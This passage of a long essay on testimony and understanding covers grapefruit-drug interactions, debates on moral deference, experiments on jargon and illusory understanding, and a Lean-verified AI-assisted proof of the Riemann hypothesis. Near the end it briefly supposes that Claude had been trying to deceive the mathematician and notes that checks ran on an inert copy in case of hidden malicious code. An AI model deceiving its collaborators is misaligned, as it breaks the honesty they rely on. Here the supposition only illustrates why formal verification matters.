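She may also wonder what "with" means. *Flavonoids and Furanocoumarins Involved in Drug Interactions* explains that the juice interferes with the way the body processes the drug, not with the drug itself. If she thought that the juice and the capsule reacted in her stomach, she could sensibly drink the juice at breakfast and take the capsule at dinner, but her gut would still be short of the enzyme by then. *Pharmacological Utilization of Bergamottin, Derived from Grapefruits, in Cancer Prevention and Therapy* reports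 that a single six-ounce glass can have the maximum effect, which researchers have observed up to 24 hours later.

Smaller doses are harder to judge. If one glass can do as much as several, she shouldn't count on half a glass doing nothing, but she can't work out from the explanation how much juice is safe or how much difference a lower dose of the drug would make. Somebody has to measure these. *The grapefruit* links the combination of grapefruit juice and high doses of some statins, which are drugs for lowering cholesterol, to a greater risk of severe muscle damage. A low dose that is safe for one patient may not be safe for another, because according to the same article, old people and people with cirrhosis of the liver are especially vulnerable.

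She could answer a new question on her own if she knew where the enzyme was. Suppose she is in hospital, about to get cyclosporine through a drip, and remembers that she had grapefruit the day before. The drug will enter her blood without passing through the wall of her gut, so the grapefruit shouldn't matter. Researchers have indeed reported the increase only in patients who swallow the drug.

A little understanding can also mislead her. Her husband takes aliskiren for his blood pressure. Her doctor's warning wasn't about aliskiren, so it gives her no reason to think that grapefruit matters to him. But if she has learned about the enzyme, she may expect grapefruit to give him too much of the drug, and the couple might even decide to save money by halving his dose and having him take it with juice. He would then get far too little. *Hazardous Interactions Between Food, Herbs, and Drugs* describes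 an analysis of 51 studies in which grapefruit juice cut the levels of aliskiren and another drug, celiprolol, by about 80 to 90 per cent. Grapefruit can also block the proteins that carry certain drugs from the gut into the blood, so somebody who knows only about the enzyme would get the direction wrong, and her husband would have been safer with an unexplained warning from his own doctor.

For most purposes, the woman can do without the explanation as long as she has a pharmacist to ring. She is far better placed than someone who knows only that a certain sentence is true, because she can recognise a grapefruit. The main practical drawback of not knowing why is that she can't always tell when she needs to ring. She might ask about a pomelo, since it looks like a big grapefruit, but she probably wouldn't think to ask about marmalade.

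### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Nobody thinks less of this woman for knowing nothing about enzymes, but many philosophers see something wrong with an adult who takes moral answers on trust. They call this moral deference, which means relying on someone else for the answer itself, not for the meaning of a word. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) discusses an example from Alison Hills. Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but has lately realised that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them further, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. Sliwa adds the stranger case of Sam, who sees a child drowning in a lake. He is wearing an expensive new suit and can't decide what to do, so he rings a friend, who tells him to save the child, and he does.

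Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, accepts that people can gain moral knowledge from testimony, but argues that acting on that knowledge alone lacks moral worth. Immanuel Kant compared two shopkeepers who give their customers the right change, one out of duty and the other because honesty is good for business. Only the dutiful one's action has moral worth. Hills imagines a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him that it was right. Unlike the selfish shopkeeper, he may mean well, and he does the right thing. But in her view his action isn't morally worthy, because he doesn't know the reasons that *make* it right and so isn't acting on them. A virtuous person, she thinks, responds to such reasons directly, without depending on other people to do so.

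Philip Nickel had already argued for something similar. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* quotes his "recognition requirement", according to which morality is supposed to guide people through their own recognition of what it requires. People must therefore understand the moral claims they act on. For Nickel, this understanding takes much the same abilities that Hills lists for understanding why a house burned down, such as handling new cases. It also takes the ability to judge whether someone else is justified in making the same claim.

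Part of this is the same problem as in the grapefruit case. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* points out that what Sam learned from his friend might not help him if he next saw a short adult drowning, or if his suit were old and cheap, and he would then have to ring again. But Hills's point about moral worth doesn't depend on new cases. Even if Sam never has to rescue anyone again, she would say that this rescue lacked something, which nobody would say about the patient's choice of breakfast.

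### Asking a friend

Sliwa thinks Eleanor and Sam are misleading examples, because people often take moral advice and there is usually nothing odd about it. A couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. A journalist going somewhere dangerous wonders whether not telling her family would amount to lying to them. The couple and the journalist each ask a friend whose judgement they trust.

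They have two good reasons to do this. One is bias, since the couple will have to pay for whatever their parents don't. If they keep thinking about the question after their friend has answered it, they may talk themselves out of the answer. The other is that some people are better at seeing such things. Sliwa compares this to reading X-rays, where a doctor needs practice to tell signs of disease from harmless blotches. Hills herself mentions Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but often fails to spot it. Jones thinks he should have believed the women he knew when they called certain men sexist, even when he couldn't see why.

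Dowding (2023), in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*, objects that Sliwa's characters are partly asking about facts, such as how the parents will react, and partly looking for reassurance about something they have mostly decided. People do both, but Sliwa had considered the point about facts. The couple might know that the richer parents would be delighted to pay and still wonder whether it was fair to ask.

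Sliwa then has to explain why the original cases seem odd. In Sam's case she blames his ignorance. Something must be badly wrong with a man who can't see that a child matters more than a suit, but since he can't, ringing a friend is the best thing he could do. He is like someone with severe colour-blindness, who should trust almost anybody's eyes before his own. In Eleanor's case Sliwa blames the controversy about meat. Eleanor could easily have asked an equally sensible friend who thought that eating meat was fine, so she can't rely on the answer she happened to get. Nor could the owner of a painting rely on one expert's opinion about whether it was a real Monet if the experts were divided. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests a related explanation, that moral deference seems suspicious because people usually defer to somebody no better placed to judge than they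 are.

The diagnosis of Sam is convincing, but the diagnosis of Eleanor is less so, because if the controversy makes her friend unreliable, it presumably makes Eleanor unreliable too. Yet few people would mind if she thought hard about meat and made up her own mind. As Hills says, people who feel uneasy about moral deference doubt that the adviser is reliable, but they also think it is important to work the matter out for themselves.

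Sliwa replies that asking for advice can itself have moral worth, if the person asks because she wants to get it right. She also finds it strange to worry about how much credit Sam deserves. If a woman who wasn't a confident swimmer shouted to a friend to jump in and save a drowning child, nobody would ask whether she deserved full credit for the rescue.

### A vote on a war

Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, goes further and argues that deference is sometimes a duty. In his main example, which Dowding quotes at length, the narrator is an Israeli who at first thinks his country is in the right whenever a war breaks out. A few weeks later he is ashamed of having thought so. His colleague Alon sees what is wrong with each war from the first day. Now there is another war. The narrator has studied the facts and thinks it is justified, Alon says it isn't, and the narrator has the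 deciding vote on whether to fund it.

Enoch thinks he should vote with Alon. Suppose the two disagreed at the start of ten earlier wars, and Enoch later decided that Alon had been right about nine. If Enoch follows his own judgment this time, he knowingly chooses the option much more likely to wrong people, when he could easily choose the other. Wanting to understand his own vote wouldn't be much of an excuse.

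Dowding agrees about the vote but argues that Alon is not a moral expert, just someone who keeps a cool head in the first weeks of a war. The narrator is betting on what he himself will think once he has calmed down. The only evidence that Alon was right before is that the narrator later came to agree with him, so we can learn little from the example about what to do with an adviser whose verdicts one never comes to share. This doesn't weaken the argument about risk, which requires only that Alon is more likely to be right, whatever the reason. If the narrator's considered judgement is too weak a test of Alon, it is hard to see why he should trust his first impression of the war instead.

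### Falling short of an ideal

Hills doesn't really disagree about the vote. She thinks having and using moral understanding is an ideal, so trusting moral testimony is usually less than ideal. But she says it is sometimes acceptable, and compares it to drinking. A temperate person would have one glass of wine and stop, but someone who knows he never stops at one shouldn't try to do the same. Similarly, some people should practise making their own moral judgements, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Sliwa likewise says it would be silly for ordinary people to try to act as an ideal agent would.

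Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, concedes even more. His title refers to an imaginary app that answers moral questions. He thinks something is wrong with relying on it, but that people might almost always have to defer when they couldn't find the answer themselves without great difficulty, because otherwise they would risk doing something impermissible. His view requires only that getting the same knowledge without deferring would have been better.

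So the value of understanding is no reason to turn down a reliable answer. Eleanor didn't understand what was wrong with eating meat before she asked, so she lost no understanding by asking. Knowing that something is wrong may also make it easier to work out why.

Being unable to explain a fact may be a reason not to stop at believing it. In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen compares two beliefs about arctic foxes, each held for twenty years purely on someone's word. It is fine to believe in this way that the foxes roam over a certain distance, but a little disappointing to believe in this way that hunting them to extinction would be wrong. He suggests that there is a standing presumption against moral deference, which other reasons can outweigh, and that how people keep their moral beliefs matters more than how they first get them.

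### Whether morality is special

Hills's argument about moral worth suggests that morality demands an understanding that facts about grapefruit don't, but it may rule out too much. *The New Puzzle of Moral Deference (2020)* points out that the argument would also count against methods nobody objects to, such as intuition. A woman may see that a joke is cruel without being able to say what makes it cruel. Hills could answer that the woman is still responding to the cruelty. That seems right, but if so, acting well can't require being able to explain one's reasons.

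*Moral Deference*, a summary of Enoch's argument, says that the unease extends beyond morality to other questions of value. Covaci (2019), in *Against Moral Deference*, finds it in deference about one's own interests and about art. A man who let his mother choose all his jobs, for example, would cause this unease even if she chose well. Covaci's explanation is that people who defer repeatedly stop exercising their valuable ability to deliberate about what to do. Deferring once, as in a phone call about a wedding, does not do this harm.

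Some moral actions do need understanding. Suppose a man tells an embarrassing story about his sister at dinner. His wife says afterwards that he ought to apologise, and he does, because he trusts her judgement. When his sister asks what he is sorry for, he says he has no idea, but his wife is usually right about these things. He has followed good advice, but the apology does almost nothing for his sister, because she wanted him to see what he had done. By contrast, if somebody asks the patient why she won't eat grapefruit, "My doctor told me not to" is a perfectly good answer. Most right actions aren't like apologies either; the shopkeeper's customers, for example, get the correct change whether or not he understands fairness.

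Much of the remaining difference between moral testimony and a warning about grapefruit is probably practical. The patient has one drug to manage and can call a pharmacist. Questions about fairness, cruelty and honesty come up every day, often with no time to ask anyone, and a person who had only a list of answers would constantly meet cases it didn't cover. We expect adults to understand these things for much the same reason we expect pharmacists, but not their customers, to know why grapefruit is dangerous.

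## Experiments on how people accept what they do not understand

The transplant patient knew she couldn't explain the warning about grapefruit, so she had a reason to ring a pharmacist. The woman with the Jacobean table didn't know how little she understood, and nothing prompted her to ask anybody. It therefore matters whether listeners usually notice that they don't understand something. Psychologists have some evidence about this, mostly from asking people to rate how credible a statement is or how well they understand it. These ratings measure whether people accept a statement and feel they understand it, but not whether they know it, which also depends on whether the statement is true and the source reliable.

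### Nonsense from a physicist

Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, showed 10,195 people in 24 countries two meaningless statements from the New Age Bullshit Generator, a website that strings spiritual buzzwords into grammatical sentences. Each participant saw one statement attributed to an authority on particle physics, a man in an old-fashioned suit pictured against a chalkboard of equations. The other was attributed to a spiritual authority, a man in robes pictured against a purple galaxy. The researchers varied which statement was attributed to which man, so that differences between the statements would not favor either man overall.

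On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the scientist's statement 0.70 points more credible than the guru's. The scientist's statement had the higher rating in every country. Religious people also rated it higher, but by a smaller margin. About 76 per cent of participants put the scientist's statement at or above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 55 per cent for the guru's.

The median answer was the midpoint, which may only mean "I can't tell", and nothing depended on the answer, so what looks like gullibility may not be. Someone who has to rate a statement she can't assess has little to go on except who said it, and scientists have been right about many things that sound unlikely at first, such as vaccination.

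The statements had no content to believe, so a participant who sincerely found one credible believed at most that the sentence was true, whatever it meant, like the members of the sect who called John Lennon "alpha-enlightened". A credibility rating can't distinguish a participant who noticed that she didn't understand and assumed the physics was beyond her from one who read some vague, uplifting message into the words and agreed with that.

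Sperber has suggested that obscurity can be an advantage. Hoogeveen and colleagues describe his "guru effect" as the tendency to value incomprehensible statements from credible sources *because* they are incomprehensible. This could happen because a reader assumes that a great thinker has something worth saying. If she cannot understand one of his sentences, she can conclude that he wrote badly or that the thought is too deep for her, and her respect for him makes the second seem more likely. She cannot credit a clear sentence with hidden depth in this way, because she can see how much is in it.

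The experiment in 24 countries doesn't test this, because both statements were obscure. A test would have to compare obscure and clear statements from the same sort of source.

### Jargon

Cruz and Lombrozo's *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants in all. In the first, 737 people read circular explanations. One was meant to explain why some candy gives off sparks when crushed: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." A second version added that charged leptons collide (electrons are leptons) and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves, which still doesn't explain why crushing candy produces light. But added jargon raised readers' average satisfaction from 2.81 to about 3.5 on a seven-point scale, without making the explanations any more comprehensible to them. When jargon *replaced*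 plain words, satisfaction rose by 0.40 even though comprehensibility fell by 0.48.

Another 733 people read good explanations, such as a full account of how crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which discharges and ends up as visible light. Adding jargon made no reliable difference to their satisfaction, and replacing plain words with jargon lowered it by 0.39. So obscurity alone doesn't seem to impress readers, at least in short scientific explanations from no one in particular, though it might if it came from a famous guru.

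Cruz and Lombrozo think that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical terms fill it. In line with this, readers reported fewer gaps in the circular explanations that contained jargon. People also preferred explanations with made-up jargon. For example, one explanation of why rotting food produces greenhouse gases used "dryholysis" instead of "hydrolysis", a word from which nobody could have learned any chemistry.

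The readers may have treated "dryholysis" much as Lisa treated "suns", as a placeholder for something that other people understand. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest this, and add that it need not be irrational. In several of their experiments, jargon also made people more eager to consult an expert before deciding whether the explanation was true. Readers who want to consult an expert have noticed that they are missing something, even if they like the explanation more than they should.

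Jargon can also put people off. In an experiment with 650 people, *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* found that jargon made scientific information harder to process, even when the text defined the terms. It also made readers feel less a part of the scientific community, which affected how interested they were and how much they thought they understood. The same readers were less inclined to believe what they read. This needn't conflict with the results about candy, since readers who could have followed the plain version have no gap in their understanding for jargon to fill.

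People who can't judge what a speaker says can still try to judge the speaker. Bower, Han and colleagues (2024), in *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, had 100 people describe pictures and answer trivia questions. Then 160 others read pairs of descriptions and guessed which writer had done better on the questions. With one description from each writer, they were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Judges who knew little about the topic went by the number of specific claims, true or false. For example, one writer captioned a photograph "Stephen King, the writer of Jurassic Park". The caption makes two specific claims, and a judge who doesn't know that Michael Crichton wrote *Jurassic Park* can't count the second against the writer.

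Counting details is a fairly good method when people are describing pictures honestly. It would work much less well on a salesman.

In three studies, McCarthy and Keil's *Jargon Jinx* found that children had some sense of who was an expert and who was easy to understand, but didn't combine the two sensibly when they judged who would be a good teacher.

### Borrowed understanding

If jargon is satisfying because it points to other people's knowledge, hearing that other people have that knowledge might have some effect by itself. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested this in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016). They invented natural phenomena, such as a rock that glows without any source of light, and described them without explaining them. In some descriptions they wrote that scientists fully understood the phenomenon, and in others that scientists didn't yet understand it. Participants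 then rated their own understanding of it from 1 to 7.

In the first experiment in Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016), with 69 people, the average rating was 2.42 when scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.79 when they didn't. The fourth, with 257 people, included a reminder that a description isn't an explanation, and the averages were closer, at 2.10 and 1.90. In the third, with 244 people, the effect didn't depend on whether the phenomena were supposed to be easy or hard to understand. This counts against the idea that people were just embarrassed to admit ignorance of something simple.

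In the second experiment, 106 people read about phenomena that scientists understood, ones they didn't, and ones they understood but had to keep secret for the government. The averages were 1.93, 1.63 and 1.77. Sloman and Rabb conclude that the effect depends on access to the explanation, although the figure for secrets is about halfway between the other two. If they are right, a person who says she understands something may partly mean that she could get the explanation.

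A later experiment makes the effect look less strange. In *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, Fullerton, Sloman and Chan (2020) repeated the test with Chinese students, 213 of whom remained in the analysis. They also added descriptions that didn't mention whether experts understood the phenomenon.

| What the description said | Average rating of one's own understanding (1 to 7) |
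|---|---|
| Experts understand it | 2.88 |
| Nothing about experts' understanding | 2.78 |
| Experts don't understand it | 2.60 |

The overall effect was small (a partial eta squared of 0.04, or roughly 4 per cent of the variation left over from other factors). The first two averages didn't differ reliably, but the third was lower than the second. So people may not have gained any understanding from the experts, but instead started with a vague idea of their own and lost some confidence in it when they heard that even the experts were baffled. That would be sensible, since a student's hunch about why a rock glows is probably wrong if geologists have had the same hunch and got nowhere. Fullerton and colleagues say that their data can't rule out a real rise as well.

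The ratings in all these experiments were near the bottom of the scale, so most participants evidently noticed that they couldn't explain the glowing rock. What they heard about scientists changed their ratings only a little. But they did know what it means for a rock to glow, which makes them more like the apprentice, who didn't know why head gaskets fail, than the commuter, who hardly knew what a head gasket was. The results are therefore evidence about whether people notice that they lack an explanation, but little evidence about whether they notice that they haven't grasped a claim.

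### Germs and angels

In four experiments, Harris, Abarbanell and colleagues (2007) found that young children believe firmly in germs and oxygen, which they can't see, and are also confident about Santa Claus and God (*Imagination and Testimony in the Child's Construction of Reality*). Children presumably learned about all four from adults, but adults don't talk about germs and God in the same way.

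McLoughlin, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *Beliefs about unobservable scientific and religious entities are transmitted*, studied 25 American parents and their children, aged about five to seven. Parent and child separately rated how confident they were that germs, oxygen, electricity, God, heaven and angels exist, then discussed them together without guidance. Both parents and children were more confident that the scientific entities exist. When parents talked about the religious ones, they expressed more uncertainty and mentioned more often that people disagree. They also stated more often whether the entities exist, with claims such as "I believe in God". The more religious parents were, the less they hedged. The way parents talked was associated with what their children believed.

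If the association is causal, children may be most confident of the things that adults don't explicitly assert. A father who tells his daughter to wash her hands because of the germs takes the existence of germs for granted, and so does she. That would fit Sperber's idea that people treat some of what they hear as plain fact and accept the rest on somebody's authority. But 25 families from one part of the United States are a small sample, and the parents' words may have mattered less than other influences, such as going to church every week.

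*Believing without seeing* (2026) reports that children think nearly everybody agrees with them. The researchers asked 116 American children, aged 6 to 12, about twelve unseen things. Children from religious and non-religious homes believed equally firmly in the scientific ones, except evolution. The two groups disagreed about the religious ones, but each expected Americans in general to share its view, so at least one group was wrong about what Americans believe.

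These ratings don't show what a child thinks a germ is. A six-year-old who is very sure that germs are real might picture tiny spiders, or just a kind of dirt. Her confidence is good evidence that she accepts what adults say, but we can infer little from it about how much she has understood.

### When listeners resist

People don't accept everything they are told. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. They compare this vigilance to walking through a crowd. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but only because they all watch one another a little, usually without thinking about it, and pay more attention when somebody is staggering. Similarly, a listener can trust a speaker and still be vigilant, since the opposite of vigilance is *blind* trust.

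This account has to deal with a well-known experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues. Their participants tried to learn words of Hopi, a Native American language, from sentences such as "A Monishna is a star". After each sentence came the word "true" or "false", and sometimes the researchers distracted people at that moment. Later, the distracted participants tended to remember false sentences as true. Gilbert concluded that people automatically accept what they hear and can reject it only afterwards, with some effort. (Mandelbaum's view, on which a reader briefly believes that dogs are made of paper, goes the same way.)

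Sperber and colleagues reply that vigilance takes effort, and that people would not make that effort for a sentence like "A Monishna is a star", because nothing that could matter to them follows if it is false. Uri Hasson and colleagues ran similar experiments with sentences like "Patrick is a good father", where it would matter if the sentence were false, and found that automatic acceptance disappeared.

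On this account, listeners should resist a claim when they can see that it matters and conflicts with something they believe, or when they have reason to suspect the speaker. Someone who hears about glorps is therefore less likely to resist a false claim about them, because she can see hardly any consequences that might matter to her or conflict with her beliefs. The account also makes Pollock's complaint about missed evidence psychologically plausible.

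The evidence Grodniewicz reviews in *Effective filtering* supports the same conclusion. People quickly reject claims that obviously clash with what they know, such as that soft soap is edible, but only someone who knows what soap is can reject that claim in this way. People are much worse at judging speakers. They tell lies from truths correctly about 54 per cent of the time, police officers do little better than anyone else, and even people who know each other well don't get above 65 per cent.

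Grodniewicz nevertheless thinks that listeners are entitled to believe what they hear. Because some people can catch liars, lying is risky and therefore less common. This protects even a listener who could never catch a liar herself. The hiker benefits if the botanist knows that she might repeat his remarks to somebody who collects mushrooms. But fear of exposure does much less to prevent honest mistakes, which are the main risk in believing a well-meaning expert.

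### Explaining it back

*Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) defines an illusion of understanding as a belief that one has understood something, when that belief doesn't match one's actual understanding. This definition includes a person who perfectly follows a false explanation, like Malfatti's beginner with the planets on their small circles. The best-known illusions are about everyday objects. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil's finding that people think they know how zips and bicycles work, but become much less confident when asked to explain them in detail.

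Cruz and Lombrozo tested the same method on jargon. They had 512 people read circular explanations, rate them, and then write their own. Afterwards, satisfaction with the jargon-filled explanations fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with the plain ones rose slightly. People also became less confident that they could explain what they had read about in jargon. Among 374 participants whose answers the researchers examined more closely, only 22 per cent of the explanations written after reading jargon still contained any. The task is much like asking the four car owners to put the mechanic's news in other words, and it seems to reveal gaps in understanding to the people themselves as well as to an observer.

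However, the researchers had predicted that jargon would make people overrate their own explanations, and it didn't. With or without jargon, the 421 other people who judged the explanations rated them higher than the writers had expected. The writers had trouble instead with predicting which of their explanations others would like. Before writing, those who would have to do without jargon could barely predict this (a correlation of 0.06), and afterwards they could do so slightly better (0.16).

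Conversational AI systems can produce a fluent explanation of almost anything, with as much jargon as the user likes. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), about 130 people looked at visualizations of how an AI system had made its decisions, with and without a written explanation from a language model. The explanations raised people's ratings of how well they understood the decisions by 0.35 and their trust in the system by 0.26. These ratings don't show whether people understood more, and a fluent but wrong explanation might have raised them just as much.

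*Irresponsible Counselors* describes an experiment in which Michael Chromik and colleagues tested how well people understood an AI system's behaviour after reading explanations of it. The participants felt that they understood it, but they were poor at predicting what the system would decide in new cases. By Hills's standard, which includes giving the right explanation in a similar case, they had not understood why it decided as it did. They hadn't noticed this, so unlike the patient with her grapefruit, they had no reason to ask anyone about it.

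## The Riemann hypothesis: a checked proof that nobody can read

The participants in Chromik's experiment thought they understood decisions that they didn't. Few people make that mistake about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics until November 2026. Mathematicians have very good reason to believe the hypothesis, but they can't yet explain why it is true.

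*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) recounts that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website. He wrote that he believed he had discovered a proof while working with Claude, the company's AI model. He didn't publish a paper, and released the proof only as about 17 million lines of computer code in a language called Lean. It covers the Riemann hypothesis and a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis for functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

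Alpöge first said that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages in ordinary language. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he admitted three days later that this was a joke. The real figure was 60,000, and he had let the proof grow because he found big numbers funny. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, still repeated the old figure on 4 December. Alpöge also guessed that most of the proof was unnecessary, and he was soon shown to be right. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines of Lean, according to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

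Alpöge can't yet explain the proof either. He says he is still working to absorb the mathematics in it (TechSpot, *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI*, 2026).

### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number *t*, roughly one number in ln *t* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in fourteen. Adding up 1/ln *t* for every whole number from 2 to a million gives an estimate of how many primes there are in that range. The estimate is about 78,630, which is about 130 more than the true count of 78,498.

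The Riemann hypothesis limits the error in such estimates. According to *The Riemann Hypothesis Part 1* (2019), Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every number *n* from 2,657 upwards, the error is at most √*n* × ln *n* ÷ 8π. For a million, this limit is about 550. Anyone with a computer can confirm that the actual error, 130, is below it, and can check many other numbers in the same way, but nobody could check them all.

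Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, rather than in terms of counting. He proposed that all the points where this function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. A reader who has followed the example about a million has understood a claim that is true exactly if Riemann's is, but not Riemann's claim itself. She has to take Schoenfeld's word that the two are equivalent.

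### What Lean does

Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. A textbook might prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing them as 2*a* and 2*b*, which add up to 2(*a* + *b*). In Lean, the author also has to supply the definition of "even" and the rule for factoring out the 2, or take them from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics already written in Lean. A program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. As Yates (2026) says in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, this is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

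A proof that passes the check can still mislead people if the formal statement doesn't mean what they think it means. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's last theorem. If someone forgot to exclude zero when translating it into Lean, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would count as a solution, and a computer could correctly certify a proof that the Lean statement is false, but that statement wouldn't be Fermat's theorem.

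Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement, which expresses "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

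1. *Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis?* It was already in Mathlib, and experts in number theory had vetted it. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge therefore couldn't have worded it to suit his proof.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
3. *Does the code prove that statement?* Two independent tools compared the theorem that Alpöge had proved with the one in Mathlib, and they matched.
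4. *Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?* It passed Lean's own kernel and several other checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages.

Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and got the same result. He also confirmed that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an extra assumption. The shortened version also passed.

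### A proof that people can read

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026) reports that Masullo had begun the work twelve years earlier and used no AI. He knew the draft had gaps and had wanted another year to fix them. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Masullo himself says the manuscript is far from ready.

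Masullo's draft reached mathematicians on the same day as the proof they couldn't read. They could read the draft, but they couldn't trust it as they could the proof. A number theorist who spent the winter on the draft might learn a great deal, but she wouldn't know from it alone that the hypothesis was true.

### Three listeners

Suppose three people hear at the end of November that the Riemann hypothesis is true. One is a number theorist who has worked on related problems for twenty years. Like the taxi driver at the garage, she knows exactly what the claim is but hasn't followed the reasoning behind it. She can do far more with the news than the taxi driver could. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". For example, in 1976 the computer scientist Gary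 Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, and showed that it never makes a mistake if the generalised hypothesis holds. She can now drop the "if" without reading a line of Lean.

The next listener is a layperson reading *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, in which the journalist Jesse Singal (2026) says that the hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and that he won't test his luck by describing it in more detail. If she learns only this, she is about as well off as the commuter. She can know that mathematicians have settled a famous question about primes and that the answer is the one they expected. It is doubtful whether she believes the Riemann hypothesis itself, since she would have accepted any other sentence about the distribution of primes just as readily.

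The layperson is also easier to mislead. Singal's article is about a supposed debunking that many people spread. She can't judge it by reading the mathematics, but she can ask whether anyone has found a checker that rejects the proof, or an expert who thinks Mathlib states the hypothesis wrongly. She understands these questions and can find out what the experts say. Unless a critic can point to such a checker or expert, she has little reason to change her mind.

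The remaining listener is a software engineer who wrote one of the independent checkers and has run it on the proof. She may know no more about the zeta function than Singal's reader, but she knows how her program works and saw it accept the proof, so she has excellent evidence that a formal statement follows from certain axioms. She still needs number theorists to tell her that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis, though they rely on people like her for almost everything else about the proof. Rubinstein comes close to filling both roles, since he can read the statement and ran the checks, but he used programs that other people had written.

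### Whose word they are taking

None of these people has to take Claude's word for anything. If Anthropic discovered tomorrow that Claude had been trying to deceive Alpöge, it would make no difference to his belief in the hypothesis, because the kernel applies the same rules to a proof whoever wrote it. Had he believed the hypothesis because Claude said so, the discovery would give him a strong reason to doubt it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) makes this point about formal proofs in general, whose correctness no longer depends on the author's reputation or diligence. The Lean and Mathlib communities even guarded against a malicious author by running their checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that no hidden code in the original could interfere.

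But if somebody found an error that all the checkers shared, everyone would have to reconsider whether the proof is correct, even if Claude had been honest. The number theorist's belief therefore rests on the checkers and on testimony from the people who ran them and reported the results, rather than from Claude. If Alpöge had posted only the 60,000 pages of prose, the number theorist would have had to trust Claude or wait years for somebody to read them.

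The programs that check a proof could themselves be wrong. *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) lists this among the problems that unreadable machine proofs would cause. Two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. That formal proof could also contain a mistake, or a computer could have malfunctioned. It is more reassuring that several checkers, written by different people, accepted the Riemann proof. As Williams (2026) argues in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, they would all have to be wrong for a false proof to get through. The checkers can't detect a misstated hypothesis, but the statement is short enough for people to read.

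### Simon says

Philosophers began arguing about proofs like this half a century ago. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. They reduced the problem to more than a thousand cases and had a computer work through them, because the work was too long to check by hand.

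The American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians could accept this only by changing what they meant by "proof". Until then, a proof was something a mathematician could survey from beginning to end. Now part of the proof was more like an experiment, and confidence in the theorem depended partly on a machine's reliability, which is a matter for engineers and physicists. He imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon, who proves many theorems in the usual way and then starts announcing results whose proofs, he says, are too long to write down but which he has verified himself. The other Martians respect him so much that they add these results to their textbooks with the justification "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, and that any difference had to come from our evidence that computers are reliable.

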